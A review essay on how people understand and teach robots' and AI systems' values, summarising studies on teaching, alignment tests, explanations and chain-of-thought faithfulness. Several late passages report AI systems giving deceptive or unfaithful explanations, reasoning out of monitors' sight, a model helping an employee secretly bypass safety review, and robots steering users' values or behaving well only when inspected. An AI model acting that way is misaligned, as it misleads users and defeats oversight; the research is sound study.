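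Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, made teaching part of how the robot plans its movements. Their experiment concerned the robot's physical behaviour, not its values. Participants steered a robot arm around four points on a table with hand gestures, while software gave the arm a bias in one direction. The robot blended each command equally with a movement of its own, and chose its movements to maximise

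−‖θ_H − θ*‖² − ‖u − u_H‖²

where θ_H is the user's current picture of how the arm moves, θ* is how it really moves, u_H is the user's command and u is the movement that the arm makes. The robot therefore tries to correct the user's picture while interfering as little as possible. To predict how that picture would change, the researchers trained a neural network on recordings of 12 people learning to control the arm without help.

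The robot taught by exaggerating the bias at first, so that users would notice it sooner. In a test with 10 other people, commands were significantly closer to the best possible ones when the robot taught than when people learned by themselves (p = 0.001). As in the closed-loop experiment, they didn't feel any difference, and they rated neither their control nor their understanding of the arm higher, perhaps because each attempt lasted only about a minute. The measurements came from sessions in which the robot was intervening, so they don't show whether people would have kept the advantage after it stopped.

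Exaggeration would be riskier for teaching values. A delivery robot that took a four-step detour to emphasise its dislike of mud would make the user overestimate that dislike. In simulations, Tian and colleagues also used the method to change a person's own goals, such as which tray they wanted to put an object in. A robot with this ability could reach agreement by changing the user's values instead of its own, and a high alignment score would not show whether it had done so.

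### Tests that the user sets for the robot

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, reverse the roles and ask how a person could test a robot, much as an examiner tests a driver. The tester doesn't need to know the robot's exact weights, only whether it will behave well by the tester's own standards. A robot counts as aligned to within ε if, in every state s,

V*(s) − V(s) ≤ ε

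where V*(s) is the most reward the tester could expect from that state onwards, and V(s) is what the robot's behaviour would earn. Both use the tester's reward function.

Brown and colleagues prove that checking whether a robot takes the right action in a finite number of situations cannot establish exact alignment if the tester assumes nothing about how the robot chooses. A robot that moves at random in four directions, only one of which is right, would pass ten checks about once in a million attempts, but the probability never reaches zero however many checks are added. A robot that makes a mistake in 1% of cases is a more realistic worry, and it would pass a hundred checks 37% of the time.

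Assuming that the robot always maximises some reward function helps, because its answers then have implications for situations outside the test. Even so, a robot with the wrong values can choose the right action. For example, a robot that penalises mud as much as ten extra steps passes every check on maps with a two-step detour, even if that penalty is wrong. A robot that gives every outcome the same reward may also choose the right action, although it has no reason to prefer it.

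Brown and colleagues show that a tester can test a robot efficiently and conclusively if the robot maximises a weighted sum of features that the tester also uses and can answer suitable questions. The tester can ask for the robot's weights, the rewards of particular states, the total reward it expects from different states and actions, or its preferences between whole paths.

Two preference questions are enough for an invented version of the delivery example. Let m be the robot's weight for a patch of mud and s its weight for a step, and suppose the tester wants mud to cost three steps. The robot should prefer a two-step detour to crossing one patch, and should prefer crossing the patch to a four-step detour. If it gives both answers, then

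4s < m < 2s

This is possible only if s is negative, and dividing by s shows that, for the robot, a patch of mud is as bad as between two and four extra steps. Every detour on the grid adds an even number of steps, so the robot will do what the tester wants on every map with a single patch. It might still fail on a map with three patches. If each patch is as bad as 3.9 steps, crossing all three is as bad as 11.7, so the robot will take a ten-step detour to avoid them, whereas the tester would want it to cross.

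To check alignment in new environments as well, the tester needs more control. Brown and colleagues prove that two specially built environments are enough to check alignment to within ε across every environment with the same states and rewards, if the tester can see everything the robot would do in both. Learning the robot's rewards would take more environments, as Amin and Singh showed, because it requires more information than a yes-or-no answer about alignment.

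These results assume the tester can write down their own reward function, which most people can't. In a driving simulation, Brown and colleagues therefore built tests from a person's choices between pairs of paths. When the choices came from simulated people, the best tests classified every robot correctly, and one of them needed only six questions. In a pilot, a test built from real people's choices was right 72% of the time.

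The same method could help users check their picture of a robot. They could enter the weights they believe it has, rather than the weights they want it to have, and the program would pick out the questions whose answers depend on that belief. For a user who thinks the robot treats crossing mud as being as bad as ten extra steps, the program would suggest trying a map with a four-step detour.

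## Whether a better-informed user teaches the robot better

Suppose the delivery robot's user, who so far has only tried to understand it, now has to teach it. The user wants crossing a patch of mud to count as three extra steps, but the robot has learned ten. If the user steers it around mud on maps with a two-step detour, the robot sees what it would have done anyway. Ten such lessons would even strengthen its mistake if it assumed that users choose noisily, for the same reason that ten detours misled the user earlier. Steering it straight through the mud on a map with a four-step detour would be strong evidence against the robot's value of ten, but the user has to know what the robot has wrong to pick that map.

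Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, reviewed 20 studies of people teaching robots and found several in which people wasted teaching effort because they misunderstood the robot. When a robot collected all its demonstrations before learning anything, and so showed no progress, people tended to repeat themselves. Some of the robots didn't learn at all, but their scripted gaze and movements led people to exaggerate their actions as if the robot were following along. The review is preliminary, and only a few studies support each of these patterns.

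### Teaching a learner whose beliefs are hidden

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe teaching as a game in which a person and a robot share one reward function that only the person knows. They prove that a person who does the task as well as possible, as if alone, is not playing this game optimally, because it can be better to do something that informs the robot.

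Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, combined this game with the noisily rational model. Leaving out the state of the world and the robot's own move, the probability that the person takes action a is proportional to

exp(β Q(a, b, θ))

where θ is the person's goal, b is the robot's current belief about that goal, and Q is the best result the team can then expect. Because b is in the formula, the same person with the same goal will act differently towards a robot that has misunderstood. The robot knows this and interprets the person's actions accordingly.

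In the paper's example, a person wants to make soup, but the robot thinks they are making salad. The person waits instead of chopping spinach. A robot that expects to be taught infers that the goal is soup, because someone who wanted salad would have chopped the spinach. A standard learner doesn't make this inference, because it assumes the person acts as though the robot already knew the goal. The table shows how often simulated teams cooked the right one of four recipes.

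| Reliability of the simulated person | Standard learning | Teaching and interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfect | 71% | 100% |

In the soup example, the person does the same things in both versions, so the whole benefit comes from how the robot interprets them. Fisac and colleagues also assume that the person can work out b from the robot's behaviour, but in the scout game, commanders who saw only proposals didn't measurably manage this.

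Even a teacher who knows b may not convey the intended goal. *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* (2019) points out that this kind of reasoning isn't guaranteed to distinguish every goal, since two goals may have the same best action.

### Watching what the robot has learned

The most direct test of the loop so far, *Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods* (Gu, Croft and Kulić, 2024), measured both the user's predictions and the robot's learning. Twenty-six people taught a simulated robot to reach one of two goals from anywhere on a grid, giving demonstrations in sets of five. After each set, one group watched five paths that the robot would now take, with successes and failures in the same proportion as across the whole grid. The other group saw such paths only at the end. Both groups saw what percentage of the grid the robot had mastered.

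Everyone who watched the sample paths taught the robot to reach a goal from every square. In the other group, six people used all ten sets of demonstrations, and four of those six still did not teach it to do so. The people who watched the paths also needed fewer demonstrations. One participant who had not seen the paths saw the percentage stop rising, "so I gave up". Another, who had seen them, realised that the robot was "not going to learn from one side".

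The group with the samples also predicted the robot better. After the first set, they correctly named 3.3 of 5 destinations on average, against 1.9 in the other group, and after the last set, 4.8 against 3.9. The early difference is better evidence because at that point both groups had taught the robot without help. By the end, the group with the samples had better-trained robots, so its users could have scored higher just by assuming that the robot would succeed. The same problem arises with the commanders who copied the mission's percentages.

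Seeing sample paths doesn't always help users teach the robot. Gu and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Sena and Howard in which teaching didn't significantly improve when users saw paths from places they had already taught or had chosen to look at. Users who don't know where the robot fails may not know where to look.

### Naming the feature that the user taught badly

A user watching a robot's path may see that it fails but not which of its weights is wrong. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) built a robot that works out which feature its teacher has neglected and asks about it.

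Their example is a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee past a laptop. The person demonstrating concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and the distance to the laptop varies from one demonstration to the next. A standard learner would conclude that the distance doesn't matter. But the person may care about the laptop and have had too much else to think about. To represent this, Merker and colleagues give the noisily rational model a separate reliability for each feature:

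P(path) is proportional to exp(β₁w₁f₁ + β₂w₂f₂ + …)

If β is zero for the laptop, its weight drops out of the formula and the demonstrations contain no information about it.

A language model first removes features that probably don't matter for the task, such as the distance to an apple. The robot then looks for neglected features by measuring how much each remaining one varies across demonstrations. In an invented example, the cup passes the laptop at 20, 45, 30, 60 and 25 centimetres in five demonstrations, a variance of about 268. Some features vary more than others even when people attend to them, so the researchers simulate many demonstrators beforehand, some who care about a feature and some who ignore it. If a variance like this is ten times as common among those who ignore the laptop as among those who care about it, and the robot started with even odds, it now assigns a 91% probability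 that the person neglected the laptop.

The robot then says that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations that focus on it. When it learns from the new demonstrations, it uses a high β for the laptop and a low β for everything else. For the original demonstrations, it uses a low β for the laptop and a high β for everything else.

In the user study, 12 people guided a real robot arm by hand. They knew all four objectives: keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and stay away from the laptop and from people. Each person taught the robot in three ways: with no guidance, after watching it carry the mug once, and after hearing which feature it was uncertain about. The outcome was the change in normalised reward. This is the true reward of the paths the robot would now choose, scaled by the range of rewards among the test paths.

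| What came before the new demonstrations | Change in normalised reward |
|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 |
| Watching the robot act | −0.016 |
| Hearing the name of the feature | +0.021 |

Naming the feature had a statistically clear (p < 0.001) but small advantage, about 4% of the range. When the feature wasn't named, the extra demonstrations made the robot slightly worse. People who watched the robot often misidentified what it had wrong.

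Most of the measured gain came from how the robot interpreted the demonstrations. When Merker and colleagues treated all the demonstrations alike, instead of giving the new ones different β values, the result after an explanation fell to −0.017, almost the same as in the other two conditions. When they used those different β values in all three conditions, explanations still gave the best result, but the differences were no longer significant.

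The explanation still helped, because it gave the robot a reason to interpret the demonstrations as focused on one feature. Participants who heard the feature's name mostly said they had emphasised it, and they paid less attention to the other objectives. A robot that treated these demonstrations as ordinary ones might conclude that the person no longer cared whether the mug stayed upright. As in the soup example, a demonstration teaches more when the learner knows what it is meant to teach. It is unclear how much worse a robot would learn if it assumed, without telling the user, that they were focusing on the right feature, and twelve people are too few to show that it would learn equally well.

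The demonstrations improved little on the neglected feature. When the robot was uncertain about people, the average score for keeping away from them was 0.418 after the explanation and 0.412 with no guidance. But participants differed much more from one another after the explanation. Some thought they should keep the arm as far away as possible, while others tried to show a safe working distance and came closer than before. Participants could learn from the explanation which feature was the problem, but not whether the robot was giving it too much weight or too little.

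The explanation also always named the right feature, because the researchers had chosen it. In simulations, where the robot had to detect the neglected feature itself, its requests generally worked better than requests about random features and nearly as well as those of a robot that was given the right feature. Nobody tested how people respond when the robot names the wrong feature.

### Better questions and better-informed answers

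*Asking Smarter Questions*, a follow-up by the same researchers, replaces the extra demonstrations with questions. The robot still starts from the user's first demonstrations, but then it shows the user two paths and the user picks one. The study separates two ways the robot can use its knowledge of the neglected feature.

The first is to ask better questions. Ordinarily, the robot would start from everything it had inferred from the demonstrations, including false conclusions about the laptop. The informed version keeps what it learned about the features the person taught well and discards its beliefs about the laptop, which the person neglected. It then picks the questions that should reduce its uncertainty most, which are now mostly about the laptop. The second is for the robot to tell the user that it is uncertain about the laptop and ask them to focus on it.

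Another 12 people answered ten questions for each of two tasks under all four combinations. The effect sizes below are the average gain in normalised reward divided by the standard deviation of individual gains.

| Compared with ordinary questions and no explanation | Effect size | p |
|---|---|---|
| Informed questions only | 1.36 | 0.003 |
| Explanation only | 1.55 | 0.001 |
| Both | 5.84 | < 0.001 |

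Each change helped by itself, and the two gains were about equal (p = 0.976). Together, the changes helped more than the sum of those gains. The last effect size would also be large if everyone gained a similar amount, so it doesn't mean that the reward rose four times as much.

The explanation again affects more than the user. When the robot gives one, its learning method assumes that the user's answer depends only on the named feature, and chooses questions on that assumption. Unlike the earlier paper, this study has no comparison that shows how much of the gain came from better answers.

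When the questions came with an explanation, participants found them easier to answer and their purpose clearer, and reported less effort (about 17 on a 100-point scale, compared with 25 without explanations). Participants weren't asked about the robot's weights, so these results don't show whether they knew them. They didn't significantly prefer the versions with explanations. One participant wasn't "sure how much to prioritize" the named feature over the others, and another liked balancing the features without help.

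Simulations suggest that this discomfort points to a real weakness. Answers about the laptop alone show that the user wants distance from it, but not how much tilt they would accept in exchange. The method also requires the squares of the weights to add up to at most 1, so if the weight on the laptop climbs from 0.6 to 0.9, the limit on the combined size of the others falls from 0.8 to 0.44. In simulations with one neglected feature, robots that gave explanations did well at first and then got worse as the questions continued. With ordinary questions, they eventually did worse than a robot that gave none. The simulated users ignored every other feature completely, which real people may not do, and the study with people stopped after ten questions. The researchers suggest widening the user's focus again once the robot has learned about the neglected feature.

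### Correcting the explanation itself

A user could also correct the robot's reasons instead of its behaviour. *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car whose training data shows drivers stopping for pedestrians with dogs but never includes a dog alone. The car may have learned to stop for pedestrians, for pedestrians with dogs, for either, or for any object, since all four rules fit the data.

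In their method, a critic asks the car to explain its reward in a familiar situation, such as a pedestrian crossing with two dogs. The car answers with a number for each feature's influence. *Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations* (2024), a later overview by the same researchers, gives an example with 0.25 for pedestrians, 0.15 for dogs, 0.50 for the two together and 0.10 for other objects. The car stops correctly here, so its behaviour wouldn't reveal a problem, but the low number for dogs suggests it might not stop for a dog alone. The critic rejects the explanation. The car then offers a second explanation, based on another reward function that fits its data, and the critic picks the better of the two.

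Each choice between explanations restricts the weights to a half-space, just as a choice between paths does. If the explanations are random and the critic is always right, k choices rule out an average of 1 − 1/2ᵏ of the possible weights, so seven rule out more than 99%. If the reward is a weighted sum and the critic can write the correct explanation, one explanation is enough because it lists the weights. This would be like letting the commander type the mission's percentages into the scout game.

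Mahmud and colleagues tested the method in five simulated tasks. The table shows the average reward in new situations for the three tasks in which the reward was a weighted sum. One kind of explanation showed the strength and direction of each feature's effect on the reward, while the other, a saliency map, showed only the strength.

| Task | No feedback on explanations | Feedback, direction shown | Feedback, direction hidden | Best possible |
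|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid water | −6.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Stop for people and dogs | −4.19 | −2.01 | −15.6 | −2.00 |
| Avoid lava | −7.72 | −2.50 | −5.50 | −2.50 |

When the explanations showed the direction of a feature's effect, feedback on them made the learned reward almost perfect. When they hid the direction, the car learned that dogs mattered but not whether they were good or bad, and it did much worse than with no feedback on its explanations. A critic can judge an explanation correctly and still mislead the robot if the explanation leaves out something essential.

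The experiments involved no human participants, so these results show what a perfect critic could achieve. The three tasks in the table used 64 choices between explanations, and the two with more complicated rewards used 256. People would probably get tired and make mistakes, particularly when comparing lists of numbers. According to the overview, the critic could be a person or a program, and future work includes explanations in ordinary language and guarantees for imperfect critics.

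### Why a more accurate picture may not help

In the scout game, commanders who got full explanations understood the scouts' values better, but this didn't measurably help the scouts learn, perhaps because the commanders were too busy or their replies too coarse. For example, a commander could know that the scouts undervalue exploration, but if all three proposed routes lead to the same amount of exploration as their alternatives, the commander can't use any of the eight possible replies to teach the scouts about exploration. The commander has to wait for a more suitable proposal, and may be thinking about something else by then.

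Demonstrations allow a much richer reply, but they take skill. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, one participant said that knowing exactly what confused the robot meant having to "think a bit more" about how to convey the correction. *Using Machine Teaching to Boost Novices' Robot Teaching Skill* (2024) describes people whose new strategies failed because they kept changing the direction of their inputs to a robot but not the size. Guidance on how to teach improved their teaching quality by 79% on skills they had practised and 64% on others. These people needed advice about teaching as well as information about the robot.

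An accurate mental model therefore seems most useful when the user decides what to teach next. The people in the grid experiment could start a demonstration from any square, so knowing where the robot failed helped them choose where to begin. Someone choosing between two paths only has to know which one they prefer, and the robot can make that answer more informative by choosing which paths to compare. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, choosing better questions without telling the user anything improved the robot's learning about as much as the explanation did.

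## When explanations fail or mislead

An explanation changes a user's picture of a robot's values only as far as the user understands and believes it, and improves that picture only if it is true. The scouts' messages probably met these conditions fairly well, but with other robots and AI systems, an explanation can leave a misconception in place or create a new one.

### What a true statement does to a confident user

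In the delivery example, a user watched ten identical detours, wrongly assuming that the robot's choices were noisy, and ended up with odds of about 53:1 that the robot's penalty for crossing a patch of mud was equal to ten steps, when it was really three. The figures below are only an illustration of how much it would help if the robot then truthfully told this user that the penalty is three steps.

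If the user thinks the robot is nine times as likely to make this statement when it is true as when it is false, Bayes' rule divides the odds by nine:

53 / 9 ≈ 6

At odds of 6:1, the user is still about 85% sure that mud counts as ten steps. It would take a factor of 53 to make the odds even, and about 1,000 to make the user 95% sure of the truth. Hearing the statement again adds little, because a robot that was wrong about itself the first time would probably repeat the mistake.

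Making the statement before the ten detours wouldn't have helped this user either. The user was only 70% sure of the wrong cost at that point, and the statement would have cut that to 21%, but the detours would then have raised it to 85%.

A factor of nine could arise if the user considers two kinds of robot. A candid robot always reports its true cost, while a scripted one always says "three", perhaps because its maker wants it to seem sensible. The table compares the possibilities after the robot has said "three", assuming the user starts with a probability of 8/9 that it is candid.

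| Possibility | Relative probability |
|---|---|
| Mud costs ten and the robot is scripted | 53 |
| Mud costs three and the robot is candid | 8 |
| Mud costs three and the robot is scripted | 1 |

The user's confidence that the robot is candid has fallen from 89% to 13% (8 out of 62), although the robot told the truth. If the robot then makes a true statement about another of its weights, the factor will be only about 1.15. A user with a strong misconception may therefore respond to a correct explanation mainly by trusting the robot less.

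A user can also believe a statement completely and learn nothing from it. "I went around because crossing mud is costly" is true whether the cost is three or ten, so the odds stay at 53:1. A user may also misunderstand a statement such as "Mud costs three steps", which could mean three steps per patch or three for a whole muddy stretch. Someone who assumes the second meaning will expect the robot to drive through three patches in a row rather than take an eight-step detour, but the robot will take the detour because three patches cost it nine steps.

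A user is better off not believing a false statement from the robot. If a user thinks the robot's cost is equally likely to be three or ten, and the robot says "three" when the cost is ten, the user becomes 90% sure of the wrong value.

### Explanations that change only impressions

Some explanations affect how people perceive a robot without measurably affecting what they conclude about it. In *Explain yourself! Effects of Explanations in Human-Robot Interaction*, Ambsdorf, Munir and colleagues (2022) had two simulated robots play Ultimate Tic-tac-toe, in which nine small boards make up a large one. The 92 participants watched three short clips and bet on the winner of each game. For two groups of participants, one robot gave a reason for each move, such as blocking its opponent, while the other only announced its moves. For a control group, neither robot gave reasons.

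Participants rated the explaining robots as livelier and somewhat more human-like, possibly just because they talked more. Ambsdorf and colleagues found no significant differences in perceived intelligence or competence, and the bets didn't clearly favour the robot that explained itself. The red robot attracted 61% of the bets when neither robot explained itself and 54% when only it did, while the blue robot attracted 39% and 44%. Both robots had learned the same strategy, so participants were right not to treat the explanations as a sign of skill.

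Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, compared seven kinds of explanation with no explanation. In the study, 286 people answered questions about short stories with advice from a virtual agent. The agent was wrong on 5 of the 14 main questions, and on those its explanations supported the wrong answer. Afterwards, participants rated the explanations on 30 statements, such as "I understood the agent's reasoning", for a total score between 30 and 210.

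Counterfactual explanations, which describe how the story would have to change for the agent to prefer another answer, received the highest ratings (177), and tables of probabilities received the lowest (145). But the groups did not differ significantly in how many questions they got right, how often they followed the agent's advice, or how much they trusted it. Across individuals, the ratings correlated at 0.56 with trust but only 0.15 with accuracy.

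In Silva and colleagues' study, the group that received no explanations filled in the same questionnaire as the other participants and still averaged 158, well above the midpoint of 120. A high score is therefore weak evidence that an explanation worked. However, the study measured how well participants answered the questions rather than how well they predicted the agent, so it could have missed a real improvement in understanding.

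### A defect that explanations did not expose

A more direct test is to give a system a known fault and see whether explanations help people find it. In *The Illusion of Competence*, Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024) did this with systems that answer questions about pictures. Participants always saw the pictures in colour, but the systems received half of them in grey. The researchers chose pictures for which a system answered correctly in colour and wrongly in grey. Eighty people saw only the answers, and another 80 also saw explanations. Everyone rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the system had various abilities.

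The table gives the average ratings for one system that received grey pictures of simple geometric objects.

| Ability | Answers only | Answers with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising colours | 1.69 | 1.93 |
| Recognising shapes | 2.08 | 2.95 |
| Recognising materials | 1.94 | 2.62 |
| Understanding the scene | 1.97 | 2.61 |
| Overall competence | 1.68 | 2.13 |

With explanations, every rating was higher, including the one for colours, which the system couldn't see. The same happened with the other systems.

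The higher ratings for shapes aren't necessarily a mistake, because a grey picture still shows shapes. The gap between the ratings for colours and shapes matters more for finding the limitation. Explanations widened this gap for both tested systems with the geometric pictures, which could have helped participants, but narrowed it for both with photographs. Sieker and colleagues conclude that explanations mostly made the systems seem more competent and did not substantially help people find the limitation.

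The likely reason is that the systems guessed colour words from the context. Given a grey photograph, one system answered that the season was fall "because the trees are green and the grass is dry". A reader would assume it could see green.

A robot could give a similarly misleading account of its values. If a language model writes the robot's explanations, it may attribute slowing down near people to safety because people usually give that reason, even if safety had no weight in the robot's plan.

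### Faith in numbers and the feeling of understanding

People may trust a list of weights because it looks precise. *The Who in Explainable AI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2021) compared three robots that carried food to trapped space explorers. The robots acted identically, but one gave reasons in ordinary language, one only announced its actions, and one displayed the numbers it used to choose them. People with and without a background in AI trusted the numbers more than was warranted, and those with the background were more prone to do so.

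The numbers were predictions of the total reward each action would eventually lead to. Such totals contain little information about values. If the scout from the earlier example displayed 0.59 for Route B and 0.49 for Route A, the commander would know which route it preferred and by how much, but not its weights, because many different sets of weights would produce those totals.

People also tend to overestimate how well they understand things, which psychologists call the *illusion of explanatory depth*. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) summarises an experiment by Rozenblit and Keil in which participants felt that they knew how objects such as zippers worked until they had to explain them in detail. The same paper describes a study by Chromik and colleagues in which people felt they understood an AI system after seeing explanations but were poor at predicting its decisions in new cases.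 According to *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021), giving people more material may not help, because it can make a system seem more trustworthy without making it any clearer.

People's sense that they understand an explanation is sometimes accurate. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), people's ratings of how easy explanations were to understand matched how well they had understood the information in them. But they also read too much into what the explanations left out. A commander who reads that a scout "wants to save more time", even if that means exploring less, might understand this perfectly and then assume, without any evidence, that the scout also puts saving time ahead of dealing with bombs.

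As one remedy, *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) proposes identifying what an explanation leaves unspecified and supplying additional explanations to prevent misunderstanding. For example, the scout could add that the message contains no information about bombs.

Users may also confuse understanding a system with being able to control it, according to *Not All Explanations Are Sought* (2026). The commanders in the scout game could easily have made this mistake, because they could only accept or reject three routes, however well they understood the scouts.

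### False reasons that sound right

In the tic-tac-toe experiment, a neural network chose each of the robot's moves, and a separate program then used 12 hand-written rules to find a justification for it. The explanations were therefore not the robot's own reasons. The robot might correctly point out that a move blocked its opponent when the network had chosen the move for some other reason. Participants could learn something about the game from these explanations, but not necessarily anything about the robot.

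The same problem may go unnoticed elsewhere. Bauer and colleagues reviewed eight human-robot studies, and none had examined whether the information people received matched the robot's internal reasoning.

A false reason can also make a false claim more persuasive. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) asked 589 people to rate 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI system labelled the headline true or false, and participants could change their rating. About half of the labels were wrong. One group saw only the labels, and the other also saw a reason for each.

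GPT-3, an early large language model, generated the reasons by completing sentences that began "This is FALSE because" or "This is TRUE because" (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, an earlier version of the paper). The researchers then filtered the results, so participants saw better explanations than GPT-3 typically produced.

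| Estimated effect on belief, in points | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Further effect of adding a reason | +0.32 | −0.72 |

People who said they knew a lot about a topic were no less susceptible to deceptive explanations. They believed a false headline slightly more when it came with one. Scores on a test of reflective thinking made no significant difference.

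Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. Danry and colleagues had not planned this comparison, and the difference may partly reflect participants' prior beliefs. If someone already believes a true headline, an honest explanation from the AI system can raise their rating only a little, while a deceptive one can lower it a lot.

When the system labelled a false headline as true, participants believed it less if the reason given, even if true, would not have supported the label. Whether the reason supported the label made no significant difference for true headlines labelled as false.

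However, good logic wouldn't protect the user of a robot. "I took the two-step detour because I'd take up to ten extra steps to avoid mud" is a valid explanation, since a robot with that preference would take the detour. It fits everything the user has seen but is still false. But the user can watch what the robot does next, whereas readers of a headline usually have to look for evidence elsewhere.

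Explanations can deceive users even when nobody intends them to. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explainable AI*, call research on explainable AI "a perfect melting pot for the generation of deceptive explanations" and demonstrate the problem in a user study. A program that learned to give whatever explanations people rated highly could drift toward deceptive ones.

### Language models' accounts of their own reasons

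A robot that plans with a weighted sum can report its weights because its program stores them. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots and some newer robots, has no such list. It generates its reasons as text, which may not match whatever produced its answer. Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it does match. Much of their evidence concerns the *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

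A common way to test whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful is to add a hint to the question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)". If the model changes its answer to B but doesn't mention the professor, its reasoning has left out a cause of the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews several studies in which models often failed to mention hints that had changed their answers. It also cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer, and that models sometimes keep reasoning long after they have settled on an answer.

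*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) examined individual steps in the reasoning of 16 models. In the general-purpose models, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary for the answer. In OpenAI's o4-mini, which developed its reasoning through reinforcement learning, 74% to 88% of the steps were necessary on five of six tasks. Unnecessary steps can still be correct, because a model may write out a sound argument for something it could have answered immediately, much as a person can explain a sum they know by heart. Such an argument is poor evidence of how the model reached its answer.

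A model's reasoning may also reveal its priorities only to readers who know its instructions. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), models were instructed to stay faithful to a source text. With one set of sources, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet argued in 65% of its reasoning that the source was misinformation before departing from it. OpenAI's GPT-4o more often departed from the source without acknowledging it. A reader unaware of the instruction would see responsible-looking reasoning from Claude and miss that it had replaced the task with a safety assessment. Knowing the instruction, a reader could tell from Claude's reasoning that it put avoiding misinformation above following the source, which they couldn't learn from GPT-4o's.

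Some models now need little written reasoning even for hard problems. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute, published in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). According to the news report, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without any written working. Earlier models could do this only for problems that would take the student about 6 minutes.

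Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found no sign that a model has special access to the causes of its own behaviour. They trained models to predict whether a particular change to a prompt would change the models' own behaviour. The models improved considerably, but a different model trained on the same information predicted a model's behaviour just as well as the model itself did.

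When models were trained to explain themselves in free text, their explanations helped weaker AI systems predict the models' behaviour. But the confident, specific claims in these explanations were often wrong, which misled stronger systems.

### Working out what a chatbot values

A chatbot user has much the same task as a commander in the scout game, but the chatbot's behaviour also depends on instructions the user may not see. Karvonen and colleagues investigated a case in which a model helped an employee secretly bypass safety review and legal oversight, and they traced this to a standing instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold". A user who saw only the conversation would probably conclude that the model cared little about oversight. A commander would make a similar mistake by thinking that a scout ignores bombs when it hasn't detected one.

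Asking the model to describe its values gives the user more testimony, which may not be accurate. The principles a company publishes for its model are also testimony. They describe what the company wants the model to value, but training may have produced different values.

Even accurate principles may not be specific enough. A list that includes honesty and kindness gives the user two features but no weights, so the user can't predict what the model will do when someone shows it a poor first novel. "Honesty comes before kindness" would be more useful because the user could then predict that the model will point out the novel's faults. Researchers could test whether published principles improve users' estimates by showing the principles to only some users, then asking every user to predict the model's answers in such conflicts.

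### How to check an explanation

The most useful test of a stated value is a situation in which it predicts different behavior from its rivals. If the delivery robot says that crossing mud is as bad as taking three extra steps, a map with a four-step detour around the mud is such a test.

Suppose the user who distrusted the robot's statement now sees the robot cross the mud on this map. As before, the crossing divides the odds that mud costs ten steps by about 296. The user's belief in that wrong cost falls from 85% to 2%, and their confidence that the robot is candid rises from 13% back to 87%. Without the statement, the same crossing would have left the belief in the wrong cost at 15%. The statement did little by itself but became valuable once the user had seen behaviour that supported it.

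The same test can expose a false statement. If the robot says three but its cost is ten, it will take the four-step detour.

Karvonen and colleagues apply this idea to language models by changing a prompt and seeing whether the behaviour changes. For example, Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code that produces random numbers, stating the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. The researchers suspected that the names "max" and "min" in the code had misled it. When they changed these to "a" and "b", it made the mistake only once in 30 attempts. A full investigation uses 5 to 15 such experiments and costs about one or two dollars. The researchers rely only on the measured results and don't assume that their explanations are correct, even when they seem compelling.

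A user can't always run such an experiment, so researchers also try to check explanations against a model's internal activity. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) translate this activity into words as the model writes its reasoning, then train a program to use the translation to detect where the reasoning becomes unfaithful. They report that the method also works on other datasets and kinds of model.

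Detecting an unfaithful account is easier than finding the real reason. Karvonen and colleagues gave AI systems three tools for reading a model's internal activity and asked them to predict how changes to a prompt would affect its behaviour. None of the tools improved the predictions. The tools' output usually included the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever the connection between them. For one tool, the output included an explicit statement that the prompt caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the changes that affected it.

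Similar tools had worked in earlier tests on models that researchers had deliberately trained to have a hidden habit. Such a habit can stand out because it introduces ideas that aren't in the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues instead studied ordinary behaviour, which had causes in the prompt.

Internal measurements would be most valuable when behaviour can't settle the question. For example, a robot might behave well only because it has recognised that someone is inspecting it, in which case another inspection would produce the same behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues regard their result as a bad sign for such cases, because the tools didn't help even with questions whose answers the researchers could check.
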